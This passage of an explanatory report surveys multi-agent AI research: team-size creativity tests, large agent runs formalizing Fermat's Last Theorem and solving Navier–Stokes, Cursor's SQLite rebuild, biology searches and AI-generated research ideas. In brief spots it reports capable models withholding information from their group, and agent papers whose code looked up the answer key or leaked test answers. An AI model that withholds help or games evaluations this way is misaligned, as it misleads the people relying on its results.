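Wu and colleagues also tested a fixed structure based on Brooks's "surgical team", in which specialists support a central figure who keeps the design consistent. It completed 86% of the required functions on average, compared with 82% for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and took about a third longer. The comparison covered only five applications, too few to draw firm conclusions from a four-point difference.

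### Teams of three and six on the same creative tasks

Studies of human teams and studies of agent teams mostly use different tasks, so the teams' losses are hard to compare. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, gave both kinds of team the same six problems, such as reducing plastic waste or coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". There were 74 human teams of three and 40 of six, mostly students and recent graduates, and they had up to 12 minutes for each problem. The AI teams that varied in size used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. GPT-4.1 also rewrote every idea in a uniform style so that the writing would not reveal its source. Five people then rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had produced it, and its creativity score was the product of the two ratings.

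| | Teams of three | Teams of six |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.155 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Neither decline was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that larger teams have worse ideas, though it gives no sign that they have better ones. Hu and colleagues, citing Steiner's concept of process losses, suggest that coordination may have cancelled the benefit of extra members. Each team submitted a single idea, so six people in one team produced half as many ideas as they would have in two teams of three. If someone had then chosen the better of the two ideas, the two small teams would probably have outperformed the large one, for both people and agents.

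The gap between people and AI was much larger than the effect of team size. Across all the models tested, AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, mainly because the raters found the AI ideas more novel. Most of that advantage did not depend on teamwork, since GPT-4.1 working alone scored 0.253. GPT-4.1 teams scored between 0.212 and 0.308 depending on the rules for their discussion. The rules made little difference for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, when it used its highest reasoning setting, with scores between 0.322 and 0.345. Teamwork may help a model less if it already considers and rejects alternatives on its own.

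### Whether stronger models organise themselves

Nearly all these experiments used models that are now at least several months old, and models may be able to learn coordination. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train models to divide work among copies, and that the fixed roles that engineers write would disappear. It expected large gains only where the parts of a job need little shared context, but it also expected that most economically relevant tasks could be divided this way.

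Ethan Mollick, a management professor, now believes that much of this has happened. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026), published on October 1, he admits he wrongly expected that people would have to design organisations of agents as carefully as companies. His main example is the thousands of agents that produced OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations with little human direction. In a smaller example, he asked GPT-6 Astra for article ideas, and it started three agents without being told how many to use. After he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen.

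These examples show that recent models can divide work without detailed instructions. They don't show how many resources coordination used, or whether organising the agents differently would have worked better with the same computing power. OpenAI's staff also chose the problems, set up the groups and redirected them once. Wang and colleagues' teams of ten are better evidence for light organisation. They did well with a forum and no assigned roles, although they used a small model.

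An experiment with a more recent model suggests that design still matters. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. Agents tend to stay with their first line of reasoning, so the phased organisation explored alternatives before a team checked each promising answer. With only 23 problems, its lead over the team of four amounts to five problems, but its gain over independent agents is too large to dismiss. On another set of tasks, a better structure for the same ten agents raised the score by up to 13 percentage points. People chose the phased structure using research on human management, the kind of work Mollick expected to become unnecessary.

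Greater ability does not guarantee better cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* describes a test in which agents were told to maximize the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. Groups running o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for groups running the weaker o3-mini. Several capable models withheld information that would have helped the group. Small rewards for sharing improved their results, so the problem was not a lack of skill.

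The opposing advice is to use one agent unless there is a clear reason not to. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that teams' apparent advantage comes largely from using more computing power, with important exceptions. In Epoch AI's own leading example, a team of Claude agents scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. A single agent cannot always use that many tokens, because its context fills up, and then a team may be the only way to put them to good use.

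The two positions conflict mainly over work that divides easily, where the case for teams has become stronger as models have improved. For a chain of dependent steps, Mollick's examples don't contradict the advice to use one agent, and the rounding failure that Destefanis and Aste describe is a good reason to follow it. When the work can be divided, it seems sensible to let a recent model propose the division, then have one agent or person check that the parts fit together.

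Agents may save the most coordination where they replace colleagues. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026), executives describe groups of two or three people who use AI to finish projects that had occupied dozens. A team of thirty contains 435 pairs of people who might need to coordinate, compared with three pairs in a team of three. But these small groups still depend on legal, marketing and sales departments that work at the old speed, and Mollick reports that the groups are causing serious conflict inside their companies. Each person directs their own agents, which do little to help the people coordinate.

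## How very large agent teams have divided one problem

None of the coordination experiments used more than a hundred agents. In 2026 several companies set hundreds or thousands of agents to work on a single project. The companies wanted a result or a demonstration, and did not measure how output changed with team size. But their accounts describe in detail how the teams divided work and where work was lost.

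### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. To *formalize* the proof, somebody has to rewrite it in Lean, including every step that mathematicians skip as obvious and a lot of background that isn't in Lean yet. A project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has five years of funding for this, and its first phase aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

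In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed a formalization in 11 days. Anthropic, which published it in September, reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng designed with colleagues at Columbia University.

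The Prove2Me platform keeps a shared graph of mathematical statements. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain the graph in *Prove2Me* using a smaller theorem, the sensitivity conjecture. An agent that cannot prove a theorem outright may submit a proof that assumes other statements, even unproved ones. The proof of the sensitivity conjecture assumes four. Each becomes a separate task, which an agent can attempt without downloading the rest of the project. Once agents have proved all four, the platform marks the conjecture as proved. Agents can split any of the four in the same way, so the graph grows downwards until every statement at the bottom has a complete proof.

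Agents could query the graph for unproved statements that were ready to work on, and search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse. Each statement had its own file, separate from its proof. In an ordinary shared project, Lean has to recheck everything that depends on a changed file, and new work waits in a single queue to join the main version. Chen and colleagues report that this queue was the bottleneck in earlier projects with large teams. On Prove2Me, a statement works like one of Parnas's fixed interfaces. Nobody can edit it after publication, and Lean checks both its proof and the proofs that use it.

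Lean can't flag a false statement, so other agents usually checked each statement before an agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day because the reviewer reasoned through a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before any agent started on a proof. The agents were also poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major component, Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening.

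The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, but they occasionally set priorities with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

The platform had checked each proof separately, so the team then rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as one Lean project. One outside program confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem, and another, an independent rewrite of Lean's core, accepted every step. A second checker is a sensible precaution because Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that made a bogus short proof of the same theorem look correct.

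Working in isolation led to a lot of repetition. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Lean's main library. By Claude's count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. These figures probably overstate the wasted labour, because copying a lemma takes much less work than proving it again.

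### The same theorem in 28.7 hours

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second formalization, published in November, by 1,000 agents running an early version of that model. They had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them. One lead agent was instructed to split the problem and assign the parts, and the other 999 were helpers.

The November agents coordinated through a shared Postgres database, a general-purpose system for storing records that can handle a thousand agents writing at once. They used it to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Each agent wrote its proofs in its own copy of the project and submitted them to a common version, where a program graded them. Prove2Me's graph had recorded how statements depended on one another and which were ready to prove, but the November agents had to decide for themselves what to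 record.

| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Supplied at the start | the theorem, public Lean libraries | 60 statements, their definitions, 47 proved lemmas |
| Shared record | graph of statements | general database |

The November team finished about nine times as fast because it needed a third of the tokens and wrote them at three times the overall rate, roughly 19,000 a second instead of 6,300. But it had at least ten times as many agents, so each agent wrote fewer tokens per hour. The agents may have spent more of their time waiting for Lean to check their work or for other agents to finish theirs.

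We can't tell how much of the saving in tokens came from better teamwork, because the second run also used a newer model and started with more of the work done. Its agents received 60 statements, the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones, so the problem was already partly divided for them. The August agents had to write those statements themselves. The second run's agents also received 47 lemmas from the August proof, which they no longer had to prove. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, credits the platform with making the first proof possible. The second run shows that a newer model with this head start could succeed without the platform.

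A fair test of team size would give teams of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same model and starting material. Martin mentions runs with 100 agents, but all the agents in a run shared one machine. More than half of those runs crashed or needed restarting when memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so they show the machine's limits but are little evidence of how well the agents worked together. In a separate Anthropic simulation, agents built games, and the share of their work that reached the common version fell as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents. The fall was steep for two older models.

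Both runs were cheap for what they produced. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for the previous model, which was roughly comparable to the one used in August. At that price, the first run's output would cost $300,000. The newer model's price is $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the second run's output would cost about $80,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the text that the agents read.

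### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Fermat agents could follow a published proof, but nobody had a complete proof to divide up for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a *singularity*, a point where its speed in the equations grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

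According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before a breakthrough on August 15. On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and responded by trying a new internal model on all the open ones.

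OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. The official problem comes in four versions, two asserting that the fluid always stays smooth and two asserting that it can break down. OpenAI gave the opposing versions to different groups. It also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours.

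That success led OpenAI to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings for new instructions. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

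One of the groups that received such guidance, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the solution on September 5. In this solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid forms a vortex that spins ever faster as it shrinks. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

This arrangement resembles Wang and colleagues' separate teams of ten, except that OpenAI's groups exchanged findings partway through. OpenAI did not run the groups without the exchange, so how much it helped is unknown.

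The solution came 88 hours after the first agents started. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from roughly 100 agents, so the full team of 10,000 worked for only part of that time. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million possible pairs, so even if every message had gone to a different pair, about 95% of the pairs would never have been in direct contact.

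Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI announced a solution to only one of these, the Euler result, alongside the proof.

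The Lean check shows that the argument is correct, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original question, which takes far less work than reading the proof. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, welcomes the result as a solution. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

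Fefferman calls the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. They had developed a way to build a singularity by combining infinitely many smooth solutions in layers, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The agents had to overcome this last obstacle, with access to a stored copy of the internet.

Whether the agents also benefited from Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work is still disputed. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on or had access to the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. The Pioneer quotes him as saying that he was making no accusation. OpenAI states in its own account that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It adds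 that records of how the two mathematicians used its products, stripped of identifying details, could have gone into improving its models, but it considers this unlikely.

The proofs alone don't settle the matter. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. An innocent explanation for the similarity is that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the broader issue is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

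The dispute affects what the 88 hours measure in a comparison of AI and human labour. If private drafts did improve the model, the 88 hours leave out part of a year's human work that went into the result. Even if they didn't, the published method had taken years to develop, and OpenAI learned from the rumour that it was a good week to try.

### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, began by having agents build a web browser called FastRender. In January, Willison (2026) described it as the work of thousands of parallel agents. In an early version of the system, Cursor found that agents without assigned roles avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and didn't take responsibility for the whole project. The company then separated planning from execution. The resulting browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

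For its next test, Cursor had agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the internet, the original code or its tests. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that planner agents split the goal into pieces, and split those again if necessary, while worker agents wrote the code. No agent did both jobs, so none had to keep both the overall design and the details in context. Lin suspects that saving context this way helps more than working in parallel does, but Cursor has not tested the two separately.

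Cursor ran its old and new systems with the same models for the same length of time. The differences were largest with Grok 4.5, and Cursor paused the old system's run with that model before its second hour ended.

| Grok 4.5 | Old system, under two hours | New system, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting edits | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

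The old system saved changes about 70 times as often, but much of this activity came from agents interfering with each other's work. Planners that had no information about each other had built the same component more than once, and three of the 54 packages were for SQL, the database query language. Over a thousand different agents had edited the worst-affected file.

Several changes to the system reduced these losses. Planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the work decided the same question. A neutral agent resolved conflicting edits, because the workers involved tended to overwrite each other's changes or give up their own. When a file grew too large, the system blocked further edits until another agent had split it. Agents could also change core code outside their own task if they left a comment explaining why. Any agent whose code then stopped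 working would find the comment and adapt.

Cursor measured progress with a public set of millions of database queries that have known answers. After four hours, the new system answered between 73% and 85% correctly, depending on the models. The old system's results ranged from 11% to 77%, so some models did fairly well even when poorly organised. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

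The choice of models had little effect on quality but a large effect on cost. Using GPT-5.5 for both roles cost $10,565, of which the workers accounted for $9,373. Using Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model, as worker cost $1,339, of which the workers accounted for $411. Nearly all the saving came from the workers, since planning cost about $1,200 in the first case and $900 in the second. Fable 5, a more expensive planner, used fewer planning tokens than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers, and the whole run cost substantially more.

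### No smaller team for comparison

The work in these projects could be divided, and a program could check the result. The check was most useful for Fermat's Last Theorem, where Lean could accept or reject each small piece within hours of an agent starting on it. On Navier–Stokes, the full Lean proof came only after the agents had found their argument. Cursor did not tell its agents about the query tests, so while working they had to rely on the compiler and on other agents' reviews. The browser had no comparably strict test and had the worst result, but it was also the earliest attempt and used a weaker system.

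None of the companies reported a graded run by one agent or a small team with the same budget. A single agent would hardly be a practical comparison for the mathematical projects, because at 35 tokens per second it would need more than five years to write the 6 billion tokens of the first Fermat proof and 118 years to write the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes. Only a large team could use that much computation within days. Nobody knows whether the problems needed that many tokens, or whether a team a tenth of the size would have solved them with a tenth of the tokens in about the same time.

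A much smaller team might sometimes be able to do similar work. Chen and colleagues compare two textbook formalizations of similar length. One used 30,000 agents running Opus 4.5, took seven days and cost about $100,000. The other used six agents running newer models through Prove2Me, took 13 days and cost about $400 for two consumer subscriptions. The larger team had thousands of times more agents but finished only about twice as fast. However, the books, models and pricing methods all differed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the models.

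Cursor could run the missing comparison most easily, since its cheapest complete run cost less than $1,400. It tried Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 separately, but apparently with the same model in both roles rather than as a single agent. It graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about quality from them.

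## Covering many fields and many problems at once

Each of those projects had a single goal. A company can also give every agent a different problem, which removes most of the need for coordination. Covering many fields is much harder for a human research organisation, because each person has to spend years learning a field before contributing to it.

### The burden of knowledge

Every discovery adds to what the next researcher must learn before reaching the frontier of a field. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the growth equation) calls this growing amount of learning the *burden of knowledge* in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). A newcomer can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or master a narrower area and depend on colleagues for everything outside it.

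Benjamin Jones tested this account with records of American inventors from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Their average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The chance that an inventor changed fields between patents fell by about 6% per decade, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17%. In fields with more earlier work to learn, inventors were more specialized and teams were larger, but inventors started at a similar age in all fields. Jones attributes the similar starting ages to people's freedom to choose their field. Few people would enter a field that required many extra years of training for the same pay, so those who enter fields with more to learn specialize instead of training for longer.

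Teams have grown in academic research too. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Even in mathematics, where nobody needs to share expensive equipment, the share of papers written by teams rose from about a fifth to more than half.

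Cheaper communication could also have made teams larger and their members more specialized. But it doesn't explain why inventors start later, and that later start is the best evidence that the burden of knowledge plays a part.

### Combining existing ideas

An example shows why specialists need to coordinate. Suppose a science contains 1,000 known ideas and each new result combines two of them, giving 499,500 possible pairs. A specialist who has mastered 100 ideas can consider 4,950 of those pairs, or 1%. Ten specialists with no overlap know all 1,000 ideas between them, but working alone they can consider only 49,500 pairs, or 10%. Each remaining pair combines ideas known to different specialists, who can find it only by talking to each other. If each result combines three ideas instead, the ten can find only 1% of the possible combinations without talking.

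A language model trains on text from nearly every field, and each copy starts with that breadth. One agent could therefore consider any of the 499,500 pairs. At 1,000 tokens each, considering them all would take about 500 million tokens, which is affordable. Considering all 166 million combinations of three would take 166 billion tokens, more than OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes equations. An agent still needs a way to choose among the combinations.

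Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, build their account of AI on this kind of search. They describe frontier science as a search through huge numbers of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests, and AI as a tool for predicting which ones are worth pursuing. Their equation is

dA/dt = ω · A · S, where ω = α · β · γ · δ

A is again the stock of knowledge, and S is the number of scientists. The four terms that make up ω measure how productive a team is at generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. The model in effect sets both λ and φ to 1 in the growth equation, so it has no crowding.

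Because the terms multiply, making one stage three times as productive triples the output of the whole process, even if the other stages stay the same. This assumption favours AI, because if a laboratory can test only ten ideas a month, giving it three times as many mostly makes the queue longer. Agrawal and colleagues recognise in their discussion that a slow stage can hold back the others. They think AI has helped most with design so far, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

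They also treat human judgment as indispensable, particularly where data are scarce. They use "judgment" to mean abilities such as weighing conflicting aims, drawing analogies and guessing at causes. They assume it will remain indispensable for roughly the next ten years, but they did not test this. The work appeared in March 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results.

### Two wide searches in biology

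In October, OpenAI, Scripps Research and the biotechnology company PerturbAI announced a search through data on mouse brains. *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (Orelli, 2026) describes the conventional experiment that produced the data. PerturbAI used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable 1,947 disease-associated genes in the brains of 74 mice, with different genes disabled in different cells, and measured gene activity in more than 7.7 million cells.

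According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), 1,946 agents connected these mouse-brain measurements to the scientific literature in 32 minutes. In the largest test, the agents cited more than 700 sources, compared with 11 for a single agent. One of their leads was that disabling a gene called Dctn1 was associated with higher activity in genes that help make cholesterol, which might link cholesterol transport to the death of brain cells.

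The researchers estimated that one person would need months to a year for the same analysis. They assumed how long a person would take to review each gene and each paper, and did not time anyone. The estimate is at least consistent with the agents' total running time, which was about 1,040 hours, or half of a full-time employee's year, if all of them ran for the full 32 minutes. On that reckoning, an hour of an agent's work replaced roughly an hour of a person's, and nearly all the speed came from running the agents in parallel.

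The researchers also asked experts to compare 20 pairs of reports without knowing which came from the large team and which from a single agent. In 60 judgments of how novel, well supported and worth pursuing the explanations seemed, the experts preferred the team's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with five ties. Experiments are still needed to find out whether the explanations are correct. People also did much of the work around those 32 minutes. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) reports that the companies had been collaborating for about a year and that PerturbAI took months to produce the data.

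In September, Anthropic reported a longer search, in which about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours going through DNA databases and found a previously unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. A month later, nobody knew what the system does. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, roughly as many as one full-time employee works in ten years.

The novelty of the finding is in dispute. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that its staff had steered the search more than the announcement implied. Anthropic replied, in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make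 a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

If the two findings are the same and independent, the human work makes it more likely that the enzyme system is real, but also means that the agents were not the first to find it. If people chose where to look, the 21-hour figure excludes the part of the job that takes the most expertise. The same doubt applies to the 88 hours that OpenAI reported for Navier–Stokes.

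### Thousands of open mathematics problems

Mathematics offers a much larger test, because people have written down tens of thousands of unanswered questions and Lean can check the answers. On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results each came from one prompt to a single agent. OpenAI ran many separate agents, each on its own problem, so it had no team to coordinate.

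According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems in its release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The results include 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-made ranking by importance. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If all 4,000 attempts, including the failures, cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $1,000 and $11,000 for each problem on which it reported a result.

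The next large effort came from volunteers. 新智元's *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年* (2026) describes Left to Solve, a website created by Guillaume Baud, an 18-year-old engineering student in France. The site lists 50,913 problems. Anyone who subscribes to a coding agent can type one command to have the agent pick a problem, write a proof in Lean and submit it. For harder problems, one agent can prove that the result follows from several smaller statements, which other agents then try to prove.

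The site counted 42 solutions on its first day and more than 2,400 after two days. Tom's Guide says AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems over the whole weekend. The number of agents is less certain, because 新智元 prints some impossible statistics, such as 1,126 proofs passing the check out of 241 submitted.

In early December, djbinder (2026) found in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people and AI had resolved, in six months, 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the recent pace is 16 times as fast as in that year.

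| Problems | Number | Resolved | Share | How people confirmed the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to Solve | 50,913 | over 2,600 | 5% | Lean proof for each |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372, some only in part | 9% | complete Lean proof for 42% |
| The 100 most discussed | 100 | 32 | 32% | varied, including Lean for the Riemann hypothesis |

The share is highest for the most famous problems, but these weren't necessarily the easiest. Companies gave them far more attention and used models that volunteers can't get. The work in Left to Solve also lasted only a weekend.

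Some of the volunteers' results were small, such as a Claude agent's 37-line Lean proof of a 2011 conjecture about a sequence of whole numbers. Others were for problems that had already been solved. The site credits an agent with a Lean proof of the Duffin–Schaeffer conjecture, which two mathematicians had proved in 2019. Putting that proof into Lean is useful, but it doesn't settle an open question. As with Navier–Stokes, somebody still has to compare each Lean statement with the original problem, and here they must also check that nobody had already solved it.

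The same confusion has arisen over the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed, which other mathematicians still work on. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although people had answered some of them years earlier. AI tools then helped move about 100 more to solved, mostly by searching the literature, according to Scientific American. Finding a forgotten answer is a good use of wide reading, but it should not count as a new result.

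By October 10, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements for OpenAI's release matched the original problems. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, which a fast and patient search could find without much insight. Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder puts counterexamples at a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

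### How varied AI research ideas are

People had already chosen the questions in all these searches. Research also requires new questions, and it may be a weakness there that every copy has the same broad knowledge. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) observe in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that a model asked for ten new fitness products gives an inventive list, but a hundred fresh sessions keep producing the same products. This matches the voting experiments, where copies also tended to agree.

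In an early test of the range of AI-generated ideas, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*) had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics and removed those that closely resembled an earlier one. Only about 200 per topic remained, and the number of distinct ideas had levelled off, so generating more would have added little.

The largest recent study is *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, by Tang and Yang (2026). They used AI agents to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine and physics to business and sociology. For each idea, the agent received five related papers and instructions to propose something new. Most agents could also search for more papers. The study used five ways of organising the agents and five models: GPT-5.4 and four open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters.

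To compare ideas, software converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar lists. The distance between two texts is zero if their lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and it grows with the angle between them.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in one area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
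| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score of the most similar human papers | 0.387 | 0.492 |

AI ideas were less varied in 11 of the 12 fields, all but mathematics. Using different models hardly increased the variety, since the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570. About 90% of the ideas included a method that the starting papers lacked, but only 10.5% included a new research question.

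The gap in variety is consistent but small, at 7.5%. The other gaps are larger but harder to interpret. In the second row, the human papers are later papers that cite at least one of the five starting papers. Researchers often cite a paper in passing, so some of these may have had a different subject. The citation score is a weak guide, because the scores of similar papers barely predicted how often a given human paper was cited (a correlation of 0.155). On that measure GPT-5.4 did about as well as people. But its ideas were the least varied of any model's, even though it was the most capable model in the study.

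Another comparison suggests that models' research ideas combine existing work more often than human ideas do. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences with those of nine models given the earlier work that had probably inspired each paper. The need to connect separate pieces of research motivated 12% of the human ideas and between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas. Merging existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models'.

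This looks like excessive combinatorial search. However, each model received four to eight papers and a prompt to look for gaps across them, which makes an answer that combines them more likely. The human researchers had no such prompt and may have started from a failed experiment or an odd measurement.

### Twelve weeks with 936 agents

Agents that run experiments might find questions that reading alone does not suggest. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. For twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, about two thirds of them on Claude models. People provided hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents shared a server for their papers, exchanged about 9,500 messages and reviewed one another's work. Most of their experiments were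 on small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

The agents were good at this kind of checking. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected something they had claimed before their papers came out. The agents also founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its editor once read the code behind three papers and within 15 minutes found a serious flaw in each, including a program that looked up the answer key. Another agent then checked its own paper, found that answers had leaked into its test, and withdrew the paper.

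Reviewers that read only the text were much less reliable. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When an editor turned 156 major criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, about half of them overturned the paper's main conclusion. The agents also misread results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed.

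The agents' papers contained fewer new ideas than human papers did. The study compared 125 agent papers with 166 human papers from leading conferences, all on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a test, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. A proposed fix beat the strongest existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents'. In separate trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader and explored less.

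This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because leading conferences reject most submissions and favour new methods that work. Nobody filtered the agents' papers this way, and the agents earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones. A second comparison matched 202 agent papers with ordinary human preprints. Two Gemini models rated the human papers only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, and rated the agents' papers two points higher for rigour. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for repeating experiments. Since most of the work was on small language models, the study provides little evidence about other sciences.

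### Why the mathematics results look different

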